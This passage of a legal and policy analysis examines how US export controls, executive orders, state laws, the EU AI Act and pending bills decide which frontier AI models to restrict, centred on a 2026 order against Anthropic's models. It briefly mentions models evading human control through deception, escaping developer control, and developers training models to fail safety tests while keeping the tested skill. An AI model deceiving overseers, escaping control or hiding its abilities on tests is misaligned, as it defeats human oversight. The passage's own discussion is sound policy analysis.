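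The procedure would have been too slow in any case for an order that lasted 18 days. It is also outdated. Its legal basis is the 1979 act, most of which Congress repealed in 2018, and it refers some decisions to "the former COCOM regime". Its list of controlled countries still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, now NATO members, alongside Russia and China.

### The two grounds for the June order

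Lutnick used an "is informed" letter rather than the control list. Such a letter lets the department impose a licence requirement on one company without publishing a rule. He cited two provisions, neither of which required him to find that the models had a net-new capability.

The first, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, concerns who might get an item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced controls of this kind in January 2021 in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). BIS's current text, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, lets it require a licence for any item under the regulations if there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach military intelligence bodies of countries such as China and Russia, or be used for certain military purposes in their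 support. An ordinary laptop could meet this condition. When officials decide which risks are unacceptable, they may consider what the item can do and whether the same users could get it elsewhere, but they don't have to. Because the provision depends on the user, it is neither a capability trigger nor an incremental-risk trigger.

The licence requirement is also severe, because BIS reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial. A Canadian hospital that applied to use Fable 5 would probably have been refused because of a risk concerning foreign military spies. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but considered a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The best defence of the wide scope is that diversion can happen anywhere, since a Russian intelligence officer can open an account from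 Germany as easily as from Moscow.

The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act, comes closer to an incremental-risk trigger. It lets the Secretary control "emerging and foundational technologies" that an interagency process has identified as essential to national security. The agencies must consider how the technology is developing in foreign countries, how controls might affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread abroad. The process must also include a period for public comment. Officials therefore have to consider foreign substitutes, but they could still control a technology after concluding that three foreign companies already had it.

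Section 4817 allows interim controls by letter, but only on technology that the agencies have identified through this process. The department therefore seems able to act without waiting for a new regulation, but only after the agencies have identified the technology. In their letter of 18 June, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published, the House members asked whether the department had complied with the interagency and public notice process and, if not, why it believed it could bypass that process.

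According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress in July that such letters need no interagency review. That explains why there was none, but not how the two models came to count as an emerging technology. BIS listed AI as a possible emerging technology in a 2018 request for public comments, but that request did not identify AI for control.

An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The expert presumably meant interim control by letter, because BIS had already used section 4817 to add a few technologies to its control list by ordinary rule.

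If the department did skip the identification, one of Lutnick's grounds was weak, but the other would still stand. Even full compliance would have required officials to examine only foreign models, so neither provision obliged them to consider GPT-5.5, an American model, though they could have chosen to.

### Whether remote use of a model is an export

The more serious legal objection is that Anthropic may not have exported anything. Its customers sent prompts and received answers, while the weights stayed on its servers. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions on similar cases, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies have relied on them for the view that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS also explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not amount to releasing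 it.

The government could reply that remote users can copy a model by distillation. The essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. If the possibility of such difficult copying does not make sharing a program an export, it is hard to see why it should make remote access to a model an export.

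Members of Congress also seem to have doubted that the power existed. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the House thought this necessary because export controls had not traditionally covered such use.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things the government might be trying to control: a model's weights, its dangerous outputs, and any access to the running model. The choice of target affects which comparison with other tools is relevant.

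Model weights fit export law best, but Fable 5's weights never left Anthropic, so controlling them would have affected only the company's foreign employees, possibly including researchers it needed to fix the safeguards. To find out what the weights would add to the tools an adversary already has, officials would have to compare whole models without their safeguards.

Controlling outputs would be more precise. The regulations cover information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which might include working attack code. Officials would then compare individual answers, so Anthropic's evidence that other models could give the same ones would be highly relevant. A description of a flaw in a public catalogue might not be controlled, since the regulations exempt published information. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that Lutnick's letter did not mention outputs or name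 any controlled item they might help someone make.

He instead restricted the models and all foreign access to them. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as extending the law to the "mere usage" of AI models. This restriction is the broadest of Rozenshtein's three possibilities and the hardest to justify by what a single bypass produced. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have claimed the exemption for widely disseminated software, but this seems doubtful because Fable 5 was a hosted model, which customers used without receiving the software.

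### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June, it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argues that the government exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

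Legion also argues that Fable 5 and its outputs are "informational materials", which Congress protected from control under the main US sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the export regulations lack this limit. But section 4817 has a similar one, because the Secretary may not use it to control technology described in the same part of the sanctions law. If a court accepted that a model is informational material, Lutnick might have to rely on section 744.22 alone.

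None of these arguments depends on whether Fable 5 could do anything new. The 2018 act also exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review, in which a court can ask whether an agency ignored important evidence. A judge would therefore have had little reason to examine the comparison with GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7.

The department withdrew the controls one week after Legion sued, and it is unclear whether the case survived. Courts generally dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer exists, but Legion could argue that the department might impose similar controls again. Lutnick had kept the power to reimpose the controls, and in July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if the companies did not cooperate voluntarily.

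### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In the early 1990s the US government treated most encryption products as munitions. From 1992 it eased exports of mass-market software only if the keys were 40 bits or shorter. Netscape, which made an early web browser, offered 128-bit keys in the US and 40-bit keys abroad.

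This was a capability trigger with an unusually clear threshold, since officials could read the key length from the product's specification. Its expected weakness was that foreign companies were selling products with longer keys, and American companies complained that they were losing customers to these foreign competitors.

President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control in November 1996, but he did not let exporters force a change in the controls by pointing to comparable foreign products. He said in his executive order that exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from foreign sources. Officials could consider foreign products but did not have to. The Bureau of Industry and Security's procedure still exempts these encryption items from mandatory review of foreign availability.

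In his order, Clinton also justified leaving out the comparison by arguing that officials could not discuss foreign availability in public or in court without revealing classified information. The same could be true of AI. If American intelligence knew how good a foreign service's private models were, an agency that justified its decisions by comparing models might have to reveal that knowledge or leave out its best evidence.

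Restricting American encryption also made some sense even though foreign products were on sale. The National Security Agency wanted to keep reading ordinary foreign communications, and most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. A strong Swiss product that few people installed did little to hinder the agency. The controls were much less useful against a careful spy or criminal who went looking for strong encryption. Someone who wants an AI model to help with hacking is more like the careful spy, so the encryption controls are a poor argument for ignoring the substitutes that person could find.

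The threshold soon rose. In December 1996 the government began allowing companies to export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine it had built for less than $250,000. At that rate, a search for a 40-bit key would take about three seconds. The government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products later that year. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a technical review.

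Foreign competition was one reason for the change. In June 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. The controls had also weakened security at home. The National Research Council found in 1996 that they reduced the supply of strong encryption to Americans, partly because companies preferred to sell one version everywhere. Online commerce needed better protection, and members of Congress were pressing for looser rules. It is hard to tell how much each reason mattered, but foreign availability did influence the policy even though Clinton had removed it from the legal test.

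Legal challenges to the controls did not clearly settle whether the government can control intangible code, though Hoefer takes the lawsuits and debates of the period to have settled that it can. In May 1999 an appeals court panel ruled two to one, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, that the licensing rules for encryption source code violated freedom of speech. The court then agreed to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the court reached a final decision. The rules had also produced strange results, as in 1994, when the State Department let people export a textbook containing printed encryption code but treated a disk with the same code as a munition.

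### The hydrogen bomb article of 1979

The US Atomic Energy Act goes further than the encryption rules. It makes all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified them. The designation applies even when someone who has never worked for the government pieces the information together from public sources.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had used unclassified publications, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government asked Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, to stop publication, and the magazine replied that the information was already public.

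Under the act, the government did not have to prove that the article contained anything new. But the US Constitution allows courts to stop publication only in exceptional cases, so Warren considered what the article would add. He found that at least some of its ideas were not public. He accepted that it was no do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster by helping it avoid "blind alleys". This is a finding of uplift, and it leaves open the possibility that a clear explanation helps someone even if most of the facts in it are public. An AI model that gathers scattered facts and explains how they fit together could help in the same way.

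Warren also reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the magazine's rights, but wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He issued an injunction in March. His reasoning resembles the argument that a government should act early when it cannot undo a release.

Evidence kept appearing that the information was available elsewhere. In May a researcher found a report containing detailed weapons information on the open shelves of a library at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake, and Warren refused to lift the injunction. On 16 September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter in which Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, explained much of the same material. The government abandoned the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article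 that autumn.

The ideas remained Restricted Data after the newspaper published them, because publication without the government's approval does not declassify them. But publication made the injunction pointless, since stopping one magazine could no longer keep the ideas secret. The library report had not had this effect, although anyone could in principle have read it. A comparison with publicly available information therefore has to account for how likely an adversary is to find that information, as well as whether it exists.

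### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced AI chips and, for the first time, put some models' weights on the control list. The rule covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations but exempted those whose developers had published the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security judged that the benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks at the time.

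BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so the effective threshold would have risen as open-weight models improved. If a Chinese company published the weights of a model stronger than an American company's closed one, the American company could export its own weights without a licence under this entry.

The rule therefore combined a compute threshold with a rough version of the comparison behind an incremental-risk trigger. The baseline was the models anyone could download, so companies could not use one another's hosted models to excuse their own. But BIS compared models by their general power, which is a poor guide to how much extra help they give with a particular attack. The rule would have exempted a closed model somewhat weaker overall than the best open-weight one, even if it was much better at designing a virus.

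The rule also exempted open-weight releases, which are the hardest to reverse. The first developer to publish weights that could enable a new kind of attack would have faced no restriction under the rule, and its model would then have helped exempt weaker closed models. An incremental-risk trigger would have applied to that first release.

The rule had little chance to affect anyone. No model on the market had crossed the threshold when BIS issued it. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". The Harvard Law Review essay describes the rule as rescinded, whereas Mayer Brown refers to a policy of not enforcing it. The department had told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised to publish a formal rescission later.

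A year later, this left Lutnick without a list entry he could readily apply to Anthropic's models. Even the old entry would not have fitted the June order well, because it controlled exports of weights and, as Mayer Brown notes, did not extend to models as such. Under that entry, Anthropic could have kept serving foreign customers from its own computers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could still use a temporary category on the control list to publish technical parameters for the models that concern it, so that every developer would know which abilities cause concern.

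### China's draft list of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026). China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

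Technologies on the list are controlled unless they are already public. This exemption follows part of the logic of an incremental-risk trigger, but it does not cover unpublished technologies that have substitutes. A Chinese company's unpublished model would not be exempt even if an American company sold foreign buyers access to a better one.

The draft also treats remote access differently from Lutnick's order. It covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but it doesn't cover letting foreigners use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. A Chinese company in Anthropic's position could therefore have kept its foreign customers if it ran the model in China.

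The effect on companies that publish their weights, such as Moonshot and Z.ai, depends largely on when a model counts as public. Weights they have already released would be exempt. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests that some might still need a licence before their first release. If so, the Chinese government would keep some control before release, the only point at which it can stop an open-weight model from spreading. The American rule of January 2025 gave up that control. The Chinese list is not yet final, but until it takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026).

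## How AI laws, orders and bills choose the models they cover

The export law behind Lutnick's order dates from 2018, before anyone sold access to a frontier model. Since 2023, presidents and legislatures have written several laws, orders and bills for such models. Most cover models based on the computing power used to train them and require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but few let a government stop a release.

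President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act) passed laws in 2025. On 2 June 2026, ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump signed an order on voluntary testing. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, is one of three main bills before Congress.

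| Text | What brings a model under it | Closest trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | High performance at tasks that pose a serious security risk; in practice, more than 10^26 training operations | Capability | Reports to the government |
| EU AI Act | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models; presumed above 10^25 operations | Capability, with a moving threshold | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports; the European Commission can request a withdrawal |
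| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Neither | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Neither | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | Probably capability | Voluntary government access before release |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | More than 10^26 operations | Neither for coverage; partly incremental for emergency orders | Published safety plans, audits and possible emergency orders |

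### The "dual-use foundation model" of 2023

In his order, Biden defined a dual-use foundation model as a large general-purpose model that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets, evading human control through deception, and "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to biological and other weapons.

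The hacking and deception examples describe what a model can do, as a capability trigger does. The example about lowering a barrier implies a comparison with how high the barrier was before, but Biden did not specify whether the non-expert in that comparison already had other AI models. The definition applied even if safeguards kept users from using the dangerous abilities, so officials would have had to judge the underlying model and treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike.

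Officials never had to apply the definition to a particular model's abilities. Until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, the reporting duties applied to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. These developers had to tell the government about their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of their safety tests. The order gave officials no power to delay or forbid a release. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order.

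### "High-impact capabilities" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models. Although this definition compares a model with what already exists, it has a different effect from an incremental-risk trigger. Let F stand for the level of the best existing model. In simplified form, the EU's definition covers a new model m if

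L(m) ≥ F

An incremental-risk trigger that used the same models as its baseline would require

L(m) ≥ F + d

where d is again the smallest increase that officials consider material. Suppose the best existing model scores 60 and d is four points. A new model that scores 60 meets the EU's definition but not the incremental-risk trigger, while one that scores 66 meets both. Anthropic's argument that rivals could do the same would therefore be no defence in Brussels, because matching the leading models is enough to bring a model under the Act.

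The definition works as a capability trigger whose threshold rises as frontier models improve. Read literally, it would stop covering a model once competitors had moved well ahead, even if the model was as dangerous as before. The Act limits this problem by presuming that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. A developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but has to supply the evidence.

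The EU AI Act requires developers of covered models to test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Developers don't need permission to release a model, but the European Commission can ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall one where it considers this necessary and appropriate. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not require the Commission to show that the model adds to what other tools offer.

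In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply, and it includes a comparison closer to incremental risk. A developer can skip independent outside testing for a particular risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant tests, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm.

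The code also requires that a reference model has either completed the code's full risk assessment or reached the market before the code appeared, and that the developer knows its design, abilities and safeguards well. Companies can assume they know their own models well enough, but Anthropic could hardly show that it knows GPT-5.5 that well. A developer also can't use a model as a reference if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Developers therefore can't use a rival's careless release to justify doing less themselves, which avoids much of the decline in standards that Williams and colleagues feared. The developer also gains little from using a reference model, since its own model remains covered and it saves only some testing.

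### Information already public in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers, but SB 53 gives it no power to block a model.

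Other tools matter only in the definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the model must have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The legislature excluded risks from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data).

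This is close to the no-AI baseline described earlier. The risk doesn't count if a model repeats a textbook passage about a toxin, but it does count if the model repeats something people could otherwise learn only from Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though anyone can download Kimi. Under this rule, Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 would not have helped it in June. Anthropic could have pointed to public catalogues that listed some of the flaws used in Amazon's tests, but those catalogues would not have covered the flaws the researchers had planted in new code.

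The exclusion covers only information, so it would not apply to a model that carries out an attack itself. It may also have a loophole, because a public website where someone has posted a chatbot's answer is arguably a source other than a foundation model. The same answer from a later chatbot might then fall under the exclusion.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It restricted release based on risk, without listing specific abilities or requiring a comparison with rival models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The amended act instead relies on published safety plans and incident reports due within 72 hours.

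### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, selects models by ability rather than training computation. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order would not cover a model that could help design a biological virus but was poor at hacking.

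The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The NSA probably knows more than any civilian body about the tools foreign intelligence services already have. That knowledge would help with an incremental-risk trigger, but a capability trigger doesn't need it. The Commerce Department, whose testing centre CAISI published the comparisons of Mythos Preview with its rivals, advises only on the testing process, and the order does not require the NSA to consult it about designations.

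A designation creates no binding duty. Agencies were to design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it and help choose "trusted partners" for early use. The government would have access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. Under the order, this period ends when those partners get the model, not at release as The Next Web describes it, so the public might have to wait longer.

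Trump had rejected a stronger draft on 21 May. It would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models, according to The Next Web. Section 3(c) of the final version provides that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The framework is therefore not a binding form of state control.

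The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls Lutnick's June 12 order a "stark contradiction" of the June 2 order. This overstates the legal conflict. Section 3(c) of the June 2 order limits only what officials can infer from that section, and the order preserves any authority agencies already have under other laws. Lutnick relied on export law, so he did not need the June 2 order's permission. The think tank's better argument is that companies will treat a voluntary request as compulsory after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

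### GPT-5.6's staged release

OpenAI faced such a request within two weeks of Lutnick's letter. On 26 June, it launched GPT-5.6 as a preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it had limited the launch at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch, according to the Center for American Progress. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, reports that OpenAI also objected to making "this kind of government access process" the long-term norm.

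The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and Forlini (2026) dates the public debut to 9 July. The partners-only period lasted 13 days. Google also gave the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, that month.

Either trigger could explain the delay. On 26 June, Fable 5 was offline and Mythos 5 was only just returning to approved organisations, so GPT-5.6 might have given the public something it could not get elsewhere. By 9 July, Fable 5 had been back for eight days, and a similarly able model would have added less. That sequence fits an incremental-risk trigger, but officials applying a capability trigger might have needed the same two weeks to test the model or let defenders use it first.

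PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, told Politico the process was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". He blamed a lack of preparation and expert staff. The framework was then more than a month from completion, so some improvisation was unavoidable. The criticism is more serious if it still applies now that the framework is finished.

### The framework that the White House would not publish

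On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework had been finished by its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft and that officials were talking to "many more" companies. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the tests and thresholds were classified, and that the framework itself was unclassified but would not be published.

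Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Hoefer told Axios that the framework was a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" and that officials were negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models separately. These details don't settle whether an American company should submit a model before publishing its weights. Any chance to prevent a dangerous open-weight release would come before publication.

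Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported in September that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had asked the White House to publish the framework. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued the Office of the National Cyber Director and three other parts of the government on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group's account of the case, Allen (2026) complains that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get access, without legal authority or outside oversight.

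Protect Democracy narrowed its request in September to the framework's text, the trusted partners, the legal authority and the terms of a related clearinghouse for software flaws. The government replied on 30 October that it would withhold everything it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it did so despite an agreement with the group the month before. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government listed 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

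- the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of the executive order dated 24 May, which officials cited as the record on legal authority
- 28 records, mostly emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release.

The government cited national security as one ground for withholding the framework. The national security exemption protects only properly classified information, so the government's lawyers appear to regard at least part of the framework as classified. The press, however, had reported in August that it was not classified. No court had ruled on the government's grounds for withholding it by early November.

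The list's earliest record about trusted partners dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's preview began and five weeks before the framework was complete. If the descriptions are accurate, the government was already treating at least one model as covered while it was still working out the process. The records do not name the model or describe the test it met.

Outsiders therefore cannot tell which trigger the framework uses. The June order's wording suggests a capability trigger, since it calls for a threshold on cyber capabilities and does not mention other tools. The law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* notes that the order does not explain how the benchmark will work, though it may signal a move away from compute thresholds. The NSA could have set a fixed score, or it could equally have set the threshold a certain distance above the best open-weight model and raised it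 as that model improved. The second option would be an incremental-risk trigger. On 13 October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the choice of covered models as unanswered.

### What secrecy does to each trigger

If a capability threshold is published, a developer can test its next model, learn in advance whether it will need review, and schedule the release accordingly. The developer can also object if officials restrict a model that falls below the threshold. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points out that if the threshold is secret, a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by approaching the government. Officials could also lower a secret threshold for one company and raise it for another without anyone outside noticing.

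Developers who knew the test questions could train a model to fail them while keeping the underlying skill, which is a good reason to hide the questions. But officials could keep the questions secret and still publish the level of ability they are worried about, as OpenAI does for its Critical level.

Secrecy makes decisions less accurate under an incremental-risk trigger than under a capability-based one. Officials' most likely mistake is overlooking a tool that adversaries already have, and developers and independent researchers are well placed to point it out. For this reason, US export rules let exporters submit catalogues and photographs of foreign substitutes. If the government keeps its baseline of existing tools secret, a developer cannot tell whether Kimi K3.1 Pro is missing from it or whether officials are relying on test results from six months ago.

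The government also has a stronger reason for secrecy here because a public comparison with foreign tools could reveal classified information, as Clinton argued about encryption. Officials could still disclose which public models they used for comparison and withhold the rest. The developer could then correct mistakes about GLM-5.3 without learning classified information about China.

Tech Policy Press suggests a compromise in which the government keeps the tests classified but publishes a changing screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers can predict whether their models will be reviewed. Developers still would not know which trigger officials apply once the review begins, so they could not tell whether evidence about a rival's model was relevant.

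Whatever the trigger, the government helps choose trusted partners, so a favoured company can get a strong model weeks before its competitors. The Center for American Progress gives the example of officials approving one political party's national committee but not the other's before an election. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders can't check because the government is also keeping the partners' names secret.

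### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, so the title does not limit the accord to unusually capable models. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026).

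These commitments contain neither trigger because they apply to named companies, not to models that meet a condition. A small developer with a dangerous model would have no duties under them, and Google's duties are the same whether or not its next model is better at hacking than its last. The commitments also do not restrict releases. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If those standards require the auditors to test models, the auditors could later supply evidence for either trigger.

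### What the FRONTIER Act counts as available

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, developed the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) from a discussion draft they had released in June. The July text covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with large revenues and AI spending would have to publish safety plans, and the very largest would also have to hire a licensed auditor. The bill would let a new Commerce Department official raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so the official could not extend the law to a dangerous model built with less computation.

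The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a comparison with other tools. Obernolte and Trahan took much of the definition from California's SB 53, with one significant change. SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, while the July text refers to "assistance that is not publicly available" and adds cyber weapons to the list. California set a level of help, as a capability trigger does, while the FRONTIER Act would count help only if people could not already get it.

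The bill is unclear about whether other AI models count as a public source. Like SB 53, it separately excludes risks from information that people can find in a source other than a foundation model, which suggests that its drafters did not want to exempt a model's risks just because another model gives the same information. But the phrase "not publicly available" has no such limit. Suppose a new American model gives help with a nerve agent that people can otherwise get only from Kimi K3.1 Pro. The developer could argue that the help is publicly available because anyone can download Kimi. The government could answer that the separate exclusion shows Congress meant to ignore foundation models.

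Under the developer's reading, the baseline would include every model the public can use, perhaps even hosted American ones. Two companies could then each defend a dangerous model by pointing to the other's. Under the government's reading, the baseline would be a world without foundation models, and the test would be close to a capability trigger. Adding a few words to the first clause would settle which baseline applies.

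The comparison applies only to help that a model gives people. A cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight counts even if other models could do the same, and so does a model's escape from its developer's control. Harm caused by a model together with other software also counts if the model contributed materially. The bill could therefore cover a model that supplies only the missing part of an attack.

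These definitions matter more than California's because they affect whether the government can intervene. An auditor who determines that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order (summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). An imminent catastrophic risk is a catastrophic risk that is present or impending, so the emergency power also depends on what is publicly available. A developer facing an order could argue that the dangerous help was already public, and the government would need evidence that it wasn't.

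For ordinary audits, the bill instead treats a developer's precautions as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This resembles the earlier comparison of the harm a model adds with the drawbacks of restricting it, but the auditor must estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Koessler and colleagues considered such estimates too unreliable to decide individual cases.

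Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as the least prescriptive of the three main proposals, with no binding federal safety standards.

### Who must prove what in the other bills

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would create an approval system, under which developers would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

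The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is uncertain, as it was for OpenAI's gpt-oss models before their release. The side that has to prove its case then loses, so who bears the burden can matter more than the choice of trigger.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would in practice have to pass a test, but the government would run it and could not blame them for weak evidence.

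In emergencies, the draft would shift the burden of proof from the developer to the government. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a targeted power to stop models that the government shows pose "a serious and immediate danger". The government could use this power almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. In that time, a developer that releases a model every three months would release six more.

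As described, both bills largely leave the choice of trigger to whoever sets the standards. A Commerce Secretary could decide that a model is acceptable because an equally capable one is free to download, or that its abilities are unacceptable regardless of what else exists. The phrase "serious and immediate danger" can also be read either way. A model that only matches GLM-5.3's abilities is dangerous in itself, but withdrawing it would remove little danger.

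The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. This third kind of rule compares a model with the past pace of progress, rather than with a fixed level of capability or an adversary's other tools. It could restrict a company that was catching up quickly, even if rivals already sold everything its new model offered. Hashim and colleagues value it as a way to slow AI systems that improve their own successors, a danger that neither capability-based nor incremental-risk triggers were designed to address.

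None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so California's reporting rules would continue alongside them. None has passed either chamber, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Any that are not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

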